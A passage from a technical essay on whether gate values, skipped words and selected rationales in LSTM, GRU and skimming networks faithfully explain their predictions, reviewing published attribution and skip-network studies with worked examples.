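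The input gate of "not" doesn't show how much the word matters either. It may be wide open in the second unit, but so might the gate of a word that stores something the network never uses. The low gate value at "good" is the informative one, and a reader of the coloured sentence would conclude from it that "good" hardly matters. That is true as long as "not" is there, since removing "good" then changes the score by only 0.2. But the colour doesn't show that another word closed the gate.

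Designers made gates depend on the previous state so that earlier words could influence what the network stores later. A word therefore influences the network directly, through the content it adds to the state, and indirectly, by changing later gates and candidates. The input gate is one factor in the direct influence.

### Different gates, same prediction

A further difficulty is that different gate values can produce the same prediction. Only the product of the input gate and the candidate, $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, enters the cell. If we halve the input gate at every word and double the weights that produce the candidate, the product stays the same. The cell, the other gates and the prediction then stay the same too, but every printed input gate value is halved. Raiman and Sidor's gate multiplies the whole word vector, so the equivalent change is to halve that gate and double the weights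 that the LSTM applies to the gated vector.

The scaling can also differ from word to word, because each word has its own learned vector and the gate and the candidate can depend on different entries of it. In "dull film overall", if the gates are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 and the candidates are −1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, the contributions are still −0.648, 0.081 and 0.100. From highest to lowest, the original gates ranked the words "film", "overall", "dull", and the new ones rank them "dull", "overall", "film". Both networks compute the same score from the same contributions, so the prediction does not depend on which ranking the gates give.

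Real networks have less freedom than this. Changing the weights of a sigmoid gate can't halve its value in every sentence. Lowering its bias by 0.69 turns a gate of 0.10 into 0.053, close to half, but turns 0.80 into 0.67. An LSTM's tanh also stops the candidate from growing beyond 1. A GRU has even less freedom, because rescaling its update gate would also change how much it forgets. But these limits come from the architecture. The task rewards correct predictions regardless of how a network divides a contribution between gate and candidate.

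Weight decay makes training less indifferent. This common technique adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the quantity that training minimises, so among networks that predict equally well it favours those with small weights. Its effect on gates is easiest to see for one word with a gate weight $a$ and a content weight $w$, no biases and an input of 1. If the word has to contribute an amount $C$, the cheapest solution is

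$$\min_{a,\,w}\; a^2 + w^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma(a)\,w = C$$

For $C = 0.4$ the best gate value is about 0.56, and for $C = 2$ it is about 0.79. Weight decay penalizes both opening the gate and enlarging the candidate, so making a large contribution with the smallest penalty requires some of each. In this small model, weight decay therefore makes the gate rise with the size of the contribution, which gives the ranking claim some support.

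It also makes gate values a poor measure of how much a word contributes. Making a word's contribution five times larger makes its gate only 1.4 times larger. A word that should contribute nothing gets a content weight of 0 and a gate of 0.5, because closing the gate would take extra weight without changing the contribution. In a real network, all words share the same gate weights, so training can't separately find the gate value that keeps the weights smallest for each word.

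In Raiman and Sidor's network, weight decay would also make it harder to avoid the gate penalty by combining small gates with large weights, because it penalizes large weights. The scale of the gates would then depend on how the researcher balances the two penalties.

### Using gates as one factor in a score

If the gate is one factor of several, the natural remedy is to compute the whole product. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, compared two ways to do this. One, the cell difference, measures how much the cell changes at a word and what that change would be worth to the classifier:

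$$w_y \cdot \big(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1})]\big)$$

The other method, the cell decomposition, uses the terms of the weighted sum, so it accounts for later forgetting. To handle the tanh, Murdoch and Szlam add the terms one at a time, starting with the first word, and record how much each addition changes the result.

In the first illustration, the cell difference at "film" is 0.17. Of this, 0.09 is what "film" writes to the cell, and the other 0.08 comes from forgetting part of "dull". The cell difference gives every neutral word after a strong one some credit for this forgetting, always toward the sentiment opposite to the strong word's. The cell decomposition instead gives "film" 0.081 and subtracts the forgotten part from the score for "dull". Both scores assign all of $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ to word $t$ and give earlier words no credit for setting the gate, so both would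 give "not" a score of 0 in the second illustration.

Murdoch and Szlam tested the scores by turning them into rules. They looked for phrases of one to five words with consistently high scores for one class, sorted them, and classified each new text by the first phrase on the list that occurred in it. On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, the LSTM was right 95.3% of the time. Rules from the cell decomposition reached 86.5%, rules from the cell difference 81.2%, and rules from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word's vector, 65.0%. On single sentences from film reviews, the cell decomposition and cell difference rules were about equally accurate, at 76% and 77%. This fits the derivation, because the LSTM has fewer steps in which to forget when the text is short.

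On questions about films, which had to be answered from an encyclopedia article, the LSTM scored 80.1% and the three sets of rules scored 74.3%, 69.4% and 57.4%, in the same order. The results show that the phrase scores identify phrases that carry much of what the LSTM learned. They are weaker evidence about individual texts, because each phrase's score is an average over all its occurrences, and the rules could be right about a text for different reasons than the LSTM.

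Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, worked out a similar score that also covers GRUs. For a GRU it is exact:

$$S_t = w_y \cdot \Big[(h_t - z_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} z_k\Big]$$

The expression in round brackets equals $(1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$, which is everything the GRU adds at word $t$. The product is the share of it that remains after the later words. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues ignore the tanh and treat the cell as $h_t / o_t$, so the score is an approximation. They too assign the whole gated update to the current word, including the part of the candidate computed from the previous state.

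They tested it on 142 film-review texts in which "but" joins two statements. From each text, they deleted the higher-scoring statement and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop means the method found the statement that the prediction relied on more.

| Score | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive decomposition | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
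| Same, ignoring forgetting | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| Gradient × input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Gradient alone | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |

Including forgetting in the score makes the drop about 50% larger for the GRU and the LSTM. This is direct evidence that a score misses something the prediction depends on if it measures only what is written to memory when the word is read. Input gate values have the same limitation. However, the test is coarse because each text offers only two choices, and the lead over gradient × input on the GRU is tiny. Du and colleagues avoided deleting single words because that can change the prediction just by making the sentence ungrammatical.

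One of their examples does test a single word. Their LSTM was 99.97% sure that a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and the decomposition attributed most of that prediction to "terribly". Replacing the word with "extremely" or "very" changed the prediction to strongly positive. A person would probably have picked "talented" or "charismatic" as the important words, so the decomposition's explanation was more faithful to the model even though it looked less plausible.

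### Should the gate get some of the credit?

The decompositions treat gates as fixed multipliers. In layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for image classifiers, this treatment is optional. The method distributes a class's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every word has a share. At each sum, the terms receive credit in proportion to their size, and the total stays the same apart from small losses. This rule doesn't determine how to split credit between a gate $g$ and a signal $s$ that are multiplied together, because neither factor produces anything without the other.

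*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) introduced the rule of assigning all the credit to the signal and none to the gate, because gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. Other researchers proposed splitting the credit equally, or giving the gate the share $g/(g+s)$ and the signal the rest. Under these two rules, the gate's credit passes back to the words and states that determined its value, so "not" could get credit for closing the gate at "good".

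When the signal is negative, the proportional rule can give the gate credit for the opposite class. For "dull", the gate is 0.4 and the signal is the candidate value, −2.0, so the gate's share is 0.4/(−1.6) = −0.25 and the signal's is 1.25. The shares become very large when the signal almost cancels the gate. With a candidate of −0.41, they would be −40 for the gate and 41 for the signal. Using absolute values avoids both problems and gives the gate a sixth of the credit for "dull".

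Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared these rules on a task with a known answer. An LSTM with a single unit read a sequence of random numbers, two of which were marked by their position in the input vector, and had to output their sum or their difference. A good explanation should give all the credit to those two numbers. They trained 50 networks for each task. They also applied the rules to a larger LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, removed up to three of the highest-scoring words from each correctly classified sentence, and measured the loss in accuracy. In the last column below, 0 is the loss from removing random words and 100 is the loss from removing words chosen by erasure itself.

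| Method | Credit on the two numbers, addition (%) | Credit on the two numbers, subtraction (%) | Effect of removing top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 99.95 | 99.3 | 97 |
| Proportional | 18.1 | 15.0 | 15 |
| Proportional, absolute values | 18.0 | 15.1 | −1 |
| Equal split | 54.1 | 42.3 | −3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9 | 49.4 | 92 |
| Gradient × input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 66 |

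Contextual decomposition, from *Beyond Word Importance* (2018), splits every quantity in the LSTM into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else. To do so, it replaces the sigmoid and tanh with linear approximations. Arras and colleagues suspect that these approximations are inaccurate for gates close to 0 or 1, which could explain why the method fails on subtraction. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to use its gates to store which came first.

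On these tests, giving the gate any credit made the explanation much worse, and close to random for the film reviews. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gave gates no relevance, and Arras and colleagues report that this version was among the best in that paper's tests at finding the noun that determines a verb's form. Someone who colours words by input gate shows only the gate and leaves out the signal, which gets all the credit under the best rule.

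But the rule fails when a word acts only through a gate. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the final reward in a simple game. A player collects coins along a line, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. For this task, they removed the forget and output gates and let the input gates depend only on the network's previous output. The trained network stored the moneybag pickup in its memory and used it to open the input gate of a unit that counted coins.

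When all the credit went to the signal, the coins received some and the moneybag received none, although the coins would have been worthless without it. With the proportional rule or an equal split, the moneybag also received credit. This matches the "not good" illustration, but in a trained network and with the gate opening instead of closing. Arras and colleagues show this in individual games and don't measure it over many, but the mechanism is clear enough.

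The best way to divide the credit therefore depends on what the network has learned to do with its gates, which nobody can know before examining it. This may also explain why, in the arithmetic tasks, the signal-takes-all rule did worse when the LSTM had more than one unit. Arras and colleagues suggested that the larger networks were storing some of the numbers in their gates.

Negation in the film-review LSTM seems to have worked more directly than in the "not good" illustration. Arras, Osman and colleagues collected 213 two-word phrases in which a negation turned a positive word negative, and computed each word's credit for the negative class using a rule that gives the gates no credit. The negation received 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. If the negation had acted only through the gate at the positive word, its credit would have been 0, so it must have added something negative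 that reached the classifier. It may also have lowered that gate, in which case 2.5 is too low, because the rule leaves out that effect.

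## Does a skipped word have no influence on the prediction?

Whether a skipped word influences the prediction depends on what the network uses to decide whether to skip it, and on how much of the computation the skip leaves out. The gates of an ordinary LSTM rarely rule a word out, since a gate of 0.4 still writes 40% of the word's candidate. Skip gates seem to do better because they are either open or closed. If a network copies its old state at a word, the word adds nothing to the state, so one would expect the same prediction without it. Engineers built most skipping networks to save computation, but they often print the skipped words in grey and describe them as unimportant.

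### Skipping a word without reading it

Skip RNN fixes the number of words it will skip before it reads any of them, as its equations make clear. Campos and colleagues compute the decision $u_t$ (1 to update the state $s_t$, 0 to copy it) from the running score $\tilde{u}_t$:

$$u_t = \mathrm{round}(\tilde{u}_t), \qquad \Delta\tilde{u}_t = \sigma(W_p s_t + b_p)$$

$$\tilde{u}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \Delta\tilde{u}_t & \text{if } u_t = 1 \\ \tilde{u}_t + \min(\Delta\tilde{u}_t,\, 1 - \tilde{u}_t) & \text{if } u_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

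The score for a word contains nothing from the word itself. After reading word $t$, the network skips

$$N = \min\{n : n\,\Delta\tilde{u}_t \geq 0.5\} - 1$$

words, for example three if the increment $\Delta\tilde{u}_t$ is 0.15. At most, the skip is a forecast that the next stretch of text will be of little use.

Such forecasts can be good. Campos and colleagues fed images of handwritten digits to their network one pixel at a time, 784 pixels per image. The network updated its state at about 379 of them and classified 97.3% of the images correctly, compared with 91.0% for an LSTM that read every pixel and 89.3% for one that skipped half of them at random. It had learned to skip the blank margins, where one blank pixel makes the next easy to predict. Words are less predictable, and Campos and colleagues say it is hard to tell in advance which words in a film review will be informative.

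A learned pattern of skips can also look purposeful when random skips would work as well. On videos of everyday actions with about 173 frames each, a GRU that skipped 40% of the frames at random scored 8.81% on the standard measure of action detection, while a GRU that had learned which frames to skip, and read about as many, scored 8.76%. Learned skipping was clearly better only when the networks read far fewer frames. At about 18 frames per video, it scored 7.95%, against 7.09% for random skipping.

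Yu, Lee and Le (2017), in *Learning to Skim Text*, introduced LSTM-Jump, which also skips words without reading them. The network reads $R$ words, uses its state to compute a probability for each jump length from 0 to $K$, and draws a length at random from those probabilities. A length of 1 leads to the next word, 5 skips four words, and 0 ends the reading. The network also stops after $N$ jumps. For film reviews averaging about 240 words, Yu and colleagues trained it with $R = 20$, $K = 40$ and $N = 5$. The network therefore has to read the first 20 words of every review and the 19 words after each word it jumps to, so the fact that it read a word doesn't show that it selected that word. Because Yu and colleagues kept the random draw after training, a second pass over the same review can also cover different words.

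Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe individual jumps as steps in a line of reasoning. In one test, the network reads a sentence with a missing word, then jumps through 20 sentences of a children's story and picks the missing word from ten candidates, including "Klaus" and the correct answer, "Skins". They suggest, only as a possible interpretation, that after reading both words twice, the network moves on to check whether "Klaus" ever comes with an exclamation mark, and stops when it doesn't find one. But the network chose each jump partly by chance and without any information about the sentences ahead, so one run is weak evidence for such a search.

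A skip decision can ignore the content of the sequence altogether. Thornton, Anumula and Liu (2019), in *Reducing State Updates via Gaussian-Gated LSTMs*, gave each unit of an LSTM a gate that depends only on the position $t$:

$$k_t = e^{-(t-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Training sets $\mu$, the position at which the gate is fully open, and $\sigma$, which controls how long it stays open. On handwritten digits, Thornton and colleagues penalised open gates and then skipped every update with a gate below 0.01. On average, 8.2% of the gates remained in use, and the error rate was 2.3%, compared with 1.3% for a network without the penalty. A gate like this would have the same value at the tenth word of every text, so its value could not indicate that word's importance. It still saves computation, as a content-dependent gate does, so successful skipping is not in itself evidence that a network can tell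 useful words from useless ones.

### Reading a word and then skipping it

In other designs, the gate takes the word as input. The decision to skip the word can then depend on the word itself, but the network has already used the word in its computation before skipping it.

Seo, Min and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Speed Reading via Skim-RNN*, combined a large recurrent network $f$ with a small one $f'$ that share a state of $d$ entries. At each word, the gate computes the probabilities of reading and skimming from the word and the previous state, $\mathrm{softmax}(W[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b)$. The new state is

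$$h_t = \begin{cases} f(x_t, h_{t-1}) & \text{if the network reads} \\ [\,f'(x_t, h_{t-1});\; h_{t-1}^{(d'+1:d)}\,] & \text{if it skims} \end{cases}$$

so skimming rewrites the first $d'$ entries and copies the rest. In one of their film-review examples, with $d = 200$ and $d' = 10$, the network skims 92% of the words and reads words such as "liked", "dreadful" and "tiresome" in full. The skimmed words still change ten entries of the state. The classifier uses those ten entries directly, and the large network takes them as input the next time it reads a word. Choosing between "positive" and "negative" takes only a single number, so ten entries offer plenty of room for evidence from skimmed words.

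Seo and colleagues tested whether the small update matters by setting $d'$ to 0, which turns skimming into skipping. The task was to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. When they varied how readily each network skimmed or skipped, skimming gave better answers for the same amount of computation. They concluded that giving some attention to unimportant words is better than ignoring them, which implies that the answers did depend on the skimmed words. Their other results are less clear, since a network that skipped 37.7% of the words reached an F1 score of 75.7 and one that skimmed 39.7% reached 75.5. In *Neural Speed Reading with Structural-Jump-LSTM*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2019) suggest that if Skim-RNN skims most of a text, one could perhaps shrink its large part without losing accuracy. In that case, much of the accuracy would come from the small network's processing of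 the words in grey.

The question-answering network has two layers, each with one LSTM reading the text forwards and another reading it backwards. Each of the four decides separately which words to skim, so one may skim a word that another reads fully. The second layer skims more than the first, which Seo and colleagues attribute to greater confidence about which words are important. It could equally be that the first layer has already mixed each word's content into its neighbours, so the second layer can get it without reading the word itself.

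Huang, Shen and Deng (2019), in *Leap-LSTM*, objected that networks which skip unseen words are "reckless and risky", and gave their gate as much information as they could afford. The probabilities of keeping and skipping word $t$ are

$$\pi_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1[x_t;\, h_{t-1};\, r_{t+1};\, n_{t+1}] + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The gate receives the word, the state before it, and two summaries of the text that follows. One of these, $r_{t+1}$, is the state of a small LSTM that reads backwards from the end of the text. The other, $n_{t+1}$, comes from a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in the next few words. If the decision is to skip, the main LSTM copies its state exactly, so the word's content never enters it. But the backward LSTM has read the word, and its output helps decide which of the earlier words the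 main LSTM keeps.

Hansen and colleagues' own network, Structural-Jump-LSTM, can skip a word after receiving it and jump over words it never receives. A small skip network takes in the word, the LSTM's last output and a record of the previous skip and jump decisions. If the result is a skip, the LSTM copies its state. If the LSTM reads the word, a small jump network uses the new output to move the LSTM to the next word, the next comma or semicolon, the end of the sentence or the end of the text. Hansen and colleagues describe Skip RNN's decisions, too, as based on the input, but in its equations those decisions depend only on the words before the skip.

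In the Hamburg dissertation *Periodicity, Surprisal, Attention*, Alpay (2021) developed ways to skip words based on either surprisal or attention scores, and suggested that selective processing can make models easier to interpret. It may well be easier to explain why such a network skipped a word, but this doesn't explain why it made its prediction. An unsurprising word can determine the answer, and Hahn and Keller found that their network reproduced a text much worse from its most surprising words than from the words it selected itself. With attention-based skipping, the network attends to the text before skipping words. In the version that ranks the attention scores, whether it skips a word also depends on the other words' scores.

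Alpay also points out that the same skipping rule can apply to each unit separately or to the whole state at once. If it applies to each unit separately, as in Thornton and colleagues' network, some units may skip a word that others read, and a picture that shows each word as either grey or black is no longer accurate.

Skipped words may have some influence on the prediction, and reading a word in full doesn't guarantee that it will have much. In *Long Short-Term Memory with Dynamic Skip Connections*, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built an LSTM that reads every word but can continue from an earlier state instead of the latest one. To predict "on" in "depend to some extent on", it should ideally combine "extent" with the state after "depend". The words "to" and "some" then affect the new state only indirectly, because the latest state, which contains information from them, helps determine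 which earlier state the network uses.

### The price of reading

The number of words a network skips depends heavily on how researchers train it. Skipping is a yes-or-no decision, which is hard to train because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the decision, so training has no gradient to follow. Alpay compares three ways around this problem.

Yu et al. and Hansen et al. used policy gradients. The network draws its decisions at random, and training makes those decisions more likely if the result was good. In LSTM-Jump, the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. All jumps in a run share that reward, apart from a correction for how well the run was expected to go. A useless jump in a successful run can therefore become more likely, and such errors average out only over many runs. Alpay calls the method unbiased but noisy.

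Campos and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if it passed its input on unchanged when computing slopes. This is simple but biased. Since $s_t = u_t\, S(s_{t-1}, x_t) + (1 - u_t)\, s_{t-1}$, where $S$ is the ordinary update, the slope of the state with respect to the decision is

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial u_t} = S(s_{t-1}, x_t) - s_{t-1}$$

Skipped words help to shape the gate during training, because its updates depend on the difference that reading those words would have made. The gate can't use skipped words once training is over.

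Skim-RNN and Leap-LSTM use Gumbel-Softmax, the noisy approximation that Li and colleagues used to push LSTM gates towards 0 and 1. During training, the state blends the outcomes of both choices, and a lower temperature brings the blend closer to one of them. According to Alpay, a low temperature makes the gradients noisy and a high one makes them biased.

Training for accuracy alone does little to encourage skipping, so researchers penalise or limit updates. Campos and colleagues add $\lambda \sum_t u_t$ to the error, which is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each update. In one experiment, the task was to recognise sine waves with a period between 5 and 6 milliseconds from 100 measurements of each wave. Three networks did this with an accuracy above 99%: an LSTM that read all 100 measurements, a Skip RNN trained without the penalty that read 55.5 on average, and a Skip RNN trained with $\lambda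 = 10^{-4}$ that read 12.7 on average. Campos and colleagues explain that many different selections of measurements are good enough. Most of the measurements that the Skip RNN read without the penalty were therefore unnecessary for the task, although it could have skipped them.

The results for text are similar. Seo and colleagues' penalty, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards a high probability of skimming. In the question-answering experiment, raising $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the share of skimmed words from 39.7% to 76.4%, while the F1 score fell only from 75.5 to 75.0. At least 36 of every 100 words went from read to skimmed with almost no effect on the answers. But a larger $\gamma$ doesn't always increase skimming. On news classification, doubling it reduced the share of skimmed words from 33.7% to 10.6% in one configuration. When Seo and colleagues trained networks from scratch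 on the questions, the networks often skimmed far too much or too little, so the researchers first trained an ordinary LSTM and converted it partway through. One can also change the threshold for skimming after training, which turns some black words grey without changing any weights.

Huang and colleagues set a target for the share of words skipped. They add $\lambda(r_{\text{target}} - r)^2$ to the error, where $r$ is the actual share, so the error grows when the network skips too many words as well as too few. With a target of 25% and $\lambda = 1$, skipping 60% would add 0.12 to the error. On news items, Leap-LSTM classified 93.93% correctly when it skipped 25% of the words, 93.64% when it skipped 57% and 92.62% when it skipped 86%. The network that skipped 25% may have kept some useless words just to stay near its target.

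Hansen and colleagues penalise their network for skipping words one at a time but not for jumping. With their usual settings, the penalty is 0.1 for reading a whole text and would be 0.05 for skipping every word individually, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. They made the penalty for skipping half that for reading to encourage jumps. Their network never skipped single words in Yelp reviews and never jumped in short film reviews. LSTM-Jump has no penalty for reading and relies on fixed limits instead. Two of these, the block size and the number of jumps, can be changed after training. On short film reviews, its accuracy was 78.3% with blocks of nine words and two jumps, and 79.3% with blocks of seven words and four jumps. Hansen and colleagues criticise such limits because they give every text the same number of jumps, whether it needs them or not.

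Hansen and colleagues' network was at least as accurate as an ordinary LSTM on all eight of their datasets, although it read only between 17.5% and 68.8% of the text. They take this to show that the skips are meaningful, because accuracy would have dropped if the network had missed important text. But a text can give the same information more than once, so the network may skip an informative word because it no longer needs it. In one of their examples, the network has to classify an encyclopedia entry about a bus as a means of transport. It skips or jumps over several nouns and names, which people would normally consider important. Once it has read enough to identify the bus, further words about buses are redundant, but they might have been decisive if they had come first.

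If skipping words makes a network more accurate, that is not good evidence that the words were noise. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Leap-LSTM beat an ordinary LSTM even when its target skip rate was 0 and it skipped almost nothing. They suspected that it had benefited from seeing incomplete texts early in training. To test this, they trained an ordinary LSTM on texts with randomly masked words, reducing the masking to zero over the first few rounds. On all five tasks, it beat the same LSTM trained without masking and came close to Leap-LSTM. Evidently, hiding words during training can improve a network even when the words are chosen at random.

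### Three networks on the same text

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of skipping networks, running Leap-LSTM, Skip RNN and Skim-RNN, the last two with LSTM units, on the same news items and marking the words each one skipped or skimmed. In an item about Lithuania's win over the United States in men's basketball at the Olympics, Leap-LSTM keeps "Olympic men's basketball", "game" and "champions". Skip RNN drops "Olympic" and "basketball", and Skim-RNN skims only the prepositions and all three uses of "the". In a business item about treasury prices, Leap-LSTM keeps fewer than a quarter of the words, among them "treasury prices", "analysts" and "market", while the other two keep more, including "a", "the", "after" and "to".

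Huang and colleagues conclude that Leap-LSTM skips more accurately because its gate has more information. That is plausible, since Skip RNN decides whether to skip "basketball" without seeing the word. But the three networks skipped or skimmed very different shares of the words. Leap-LSTM had a target of 90% and skipped 86% of the words in the news test set, whereas Skip RNN skipped 20% and Skim-RNN skimmed 50%. A network that keeps four words out of five will keep many prepositions however good its gate is. A fair comparison would have set all three to the same rate.

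Leap-LSTM's selection of words looked the most sensible, but at these settings it was the least accurate of the three models. It classified 92.62% of the news items correctly, compared with 92.72% for Skip RNN and 93.48% for Skim-RNN. Leap-LSTM overtook both only with a lower target skip rate, at which it kept more words.

Skip RNN's grey "basketball" is implausible but faithful. The network skipped the word without processing it, so the word's content did not affect the label.

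Huang and colleagues also calculated how often Leap-LSTM kept each word across many short encyclopedia entries, and listed the top five words for each category. The lists include "fc", "club" and "Olympics" for athletes, "festival", "award" and "role" for films, and "mollusk", "wingspan" and "moist" for animals. The network kept every occurrence of some words. These lists are better evidence than two news items, and they show that the gate responds to words that reveal the topic. They still support only the plausibility claim, because a particular prediction may not have depended on the words with high keep rates.

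A further experiment casts some doubt on how much the gate relies on the word itself. Huang and colleagues removed one input of the gate at a time and retested Leap-LSTM on the news items. Without the current word, accuracy fell by 0.67 points when the target was 90%, but by only 0.01 points when it was 60%. Without the two summaries of the following text, it fell by 0.37 and 0.25 points. Chance may account for some of these small differences. But at the 60% target, the gate worked practically as well without the current word as with it, so good accuracy at that setting is little evidence that the gate judged the words correctly.

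### What a skip guarantees

Whether a skipped word influenced the prediction depends partly on whether one tests this by replacing the word or deleting it. Suppose Skip RNN reads "This new film is not good" and its increment after "This" is 0.15. It skips "new", "film" and "is", reads "not", and, if the next increment is above 0.5, reads "good" too. Replacing "new" with any other word changes nothing, because the network never reads that position, so the word's importance measured by replacement is exactly 0. Deleting "new" moves the rest of the sentence forward by one place, so the network skips "film", "is" and "not", reads "good", and may classify the review as positive. Measured by deletion, the importance of "new" may therefore be very large.

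The table lists what a skipped word can still affect in each design. It omits the random draws, which can change LSTM-Jump's prediction even when the text stays the same.

| Network | Gate uses the word | Old state copied in full | What the skipped word can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip RNN | No | Yes | Which later words the network reads, if one deletes the word |
| LSTM-Jump | No | Yes | The same |
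| Structural-Jump-LSTM, jumping | No | Yes | Nothing, unless it is a punctuation mark where a jump could end |
| Structural-Jump-LSTM, skipping | Yes | Yes | Its own skip, and the next decision through the record of the last one |
| Leap-LSTM | Yes | Yes | Its own skip, and the decisions at all earlier words |
| Skim-RNN | Yes | No | Part of the state, and through it every later decision and update |

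Jumps that end at punctuation give the strongest guarantee that skipped words had no influence. If Structural-Jump-LSTM jumps to the end of a sentence, replacing or deleting any ordinary word in between doesn't change where the network resumes or its state there. Replacing or deleting anything after LSTM-Jump draws a 0 and stops reading also has no effect. When Skip RNN or LSTM-Jump skips words in the middle of a text, the guarantee is only that their content had no influence.

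This guarantee is narrower when the gate uses the word, because a different word in the same place might have led the network to read it. The prediction can therefore depend on which word is there. In Structural-Jump-LSTM, replacing a skipped word with another that the gate would also skip doesn't change the prediction. Leap-LSTM doesn't guarantee this, because a skipped word can affect whether the gate keeps the word before it. In a review containing "good luck staying awake", the gate might skip "good" because "luck" follows, and then skip "luck" as well. Without "luck", the gate would keep "good" and the prediction might turn positive. "Luck" would then have changed the prediction although the main LSTM never read it, much as "not" can act through the gate at "good" in an ordinary LSTM. If a gate reads the whole text, its choice of which words to keep could even encode the label.

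Skim-RNN does not guarantee that the words it skims, shown in grey, have little influence on the prediction. A skimmed word changes fewer entries of the state than a fully read word, but the design does not limit how much the prediction depends on those entries.

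## Can the choice of words give away the answer by itself?

In most skipping networks, a skipped word can still affect the prediction. A stricter design uses two networks: a selector that reads the text and keeps a few words, called the rationale, and a classifier that makes the prediction from those words alone. This is the best case for trusting a gate, because the classifier never receives the other words. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) cites the argument that such a selection is more faithful "by construction". But the selector reads the whole text before it chooses, so it can compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, even if those words have nothing to do with the answer.

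### The selector and the classifier

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews. Their selector is a recurrent network that reads the review in both directions and computes the probability of keeping each word:

$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(W[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b)$$

A random draw then sets the gate $z_t$ to 1 or 0. The classifier, also a recurrent network, receives the words with $z_t = 1$ and predicts a rating $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1. The two networks train together to minimise the average of

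$$(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $y$ is the true rating. The second term charges for every word kept, and the third for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$, so three adjacent words in the middle of a review cost $7\lambda_1$ and three scattered ones cost $15\lambda_1$.

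Yes-or-no draws have no gradient, so they had to train the selector with noisy policy gradients, like LSTM-Jump. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, found a way round this. Their selector outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, for each word, and turns a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 into a gate value:

$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad z = \min\!\big(1, \max(0,\; l + (r-l)\,k)\big)$$

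The constants $l$ and $r$ lie just outside the range from 0 to 1, for example at −0.1 and 1.1, so the last step clips some values to exactly 0 or 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of 0.1 gives a gate value of 0, a draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. This gate is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. Gate values between 0 and 1 vary smoothly with $a$ and $b$, so training can use their gradients. The expected number of words kept also has a simple formula, so Bastings and colleagues could choose a target share of words and let training adjust the penalty until the selector met it.

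The reviews average about 145 words and have separate ratings for look, smell and palate. The selectors had no labels showing which words to keep. The researchers tested them on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect that each sentence describes. The table gives the percentage of kept words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. The selectors kept 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for the other two.

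| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector of Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Selector of Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These figures are impressive for selectors trained only on the ratings. But they measure plausibility, and by a lenient standard, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct. A selector that kept only the full stop at the end of each sentence about the beer's appearance would score 100%.

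### A full stop for good, a comma for bad

Suppose the training reviews all resemble these two: "The colour is rich, and the head lasts." and "The colour is dull, and the head fades." The first is positive and the second negative. Each contains one comma and one full stop, so punctuation is no evidence either way. The selector has read the whole review and keeps the full stop if the review is positive and the comma if it is negative. Then

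$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{the review contains a full stop}) = 0.5$$
$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{the selector keeps the full stop}) = 1$$

The classifier only has to learn which label each mark stands for to be right every time. Its rationale is one character long and explains nothing. The penalty on length doesn't discourage this, because no rationale could be shorter. The selector alone now determines the review's label, and nothing in the display shows how.

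The punctuation code is an example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* by Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), who call such selections degenerate. They point out that any selector and classifier trained together this way can end up with a code if the selector can guess the label. The code can also be a word's position. In another of their examples, the selector keeps the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one.

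Longer rationales allow far richer codes. There are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose 14 words out of 145, and encoding a positive or negative label needs only two of them. A classifier can tell many of these choices apart if it has the positions of the kept words. The classifier that Bastings and colleagues built can get these positions, because it receives each dropped word as a vector of zeros and its LSTM still updates its state at that word. A partly open gate also passes on its own value by scaling the word's vector.

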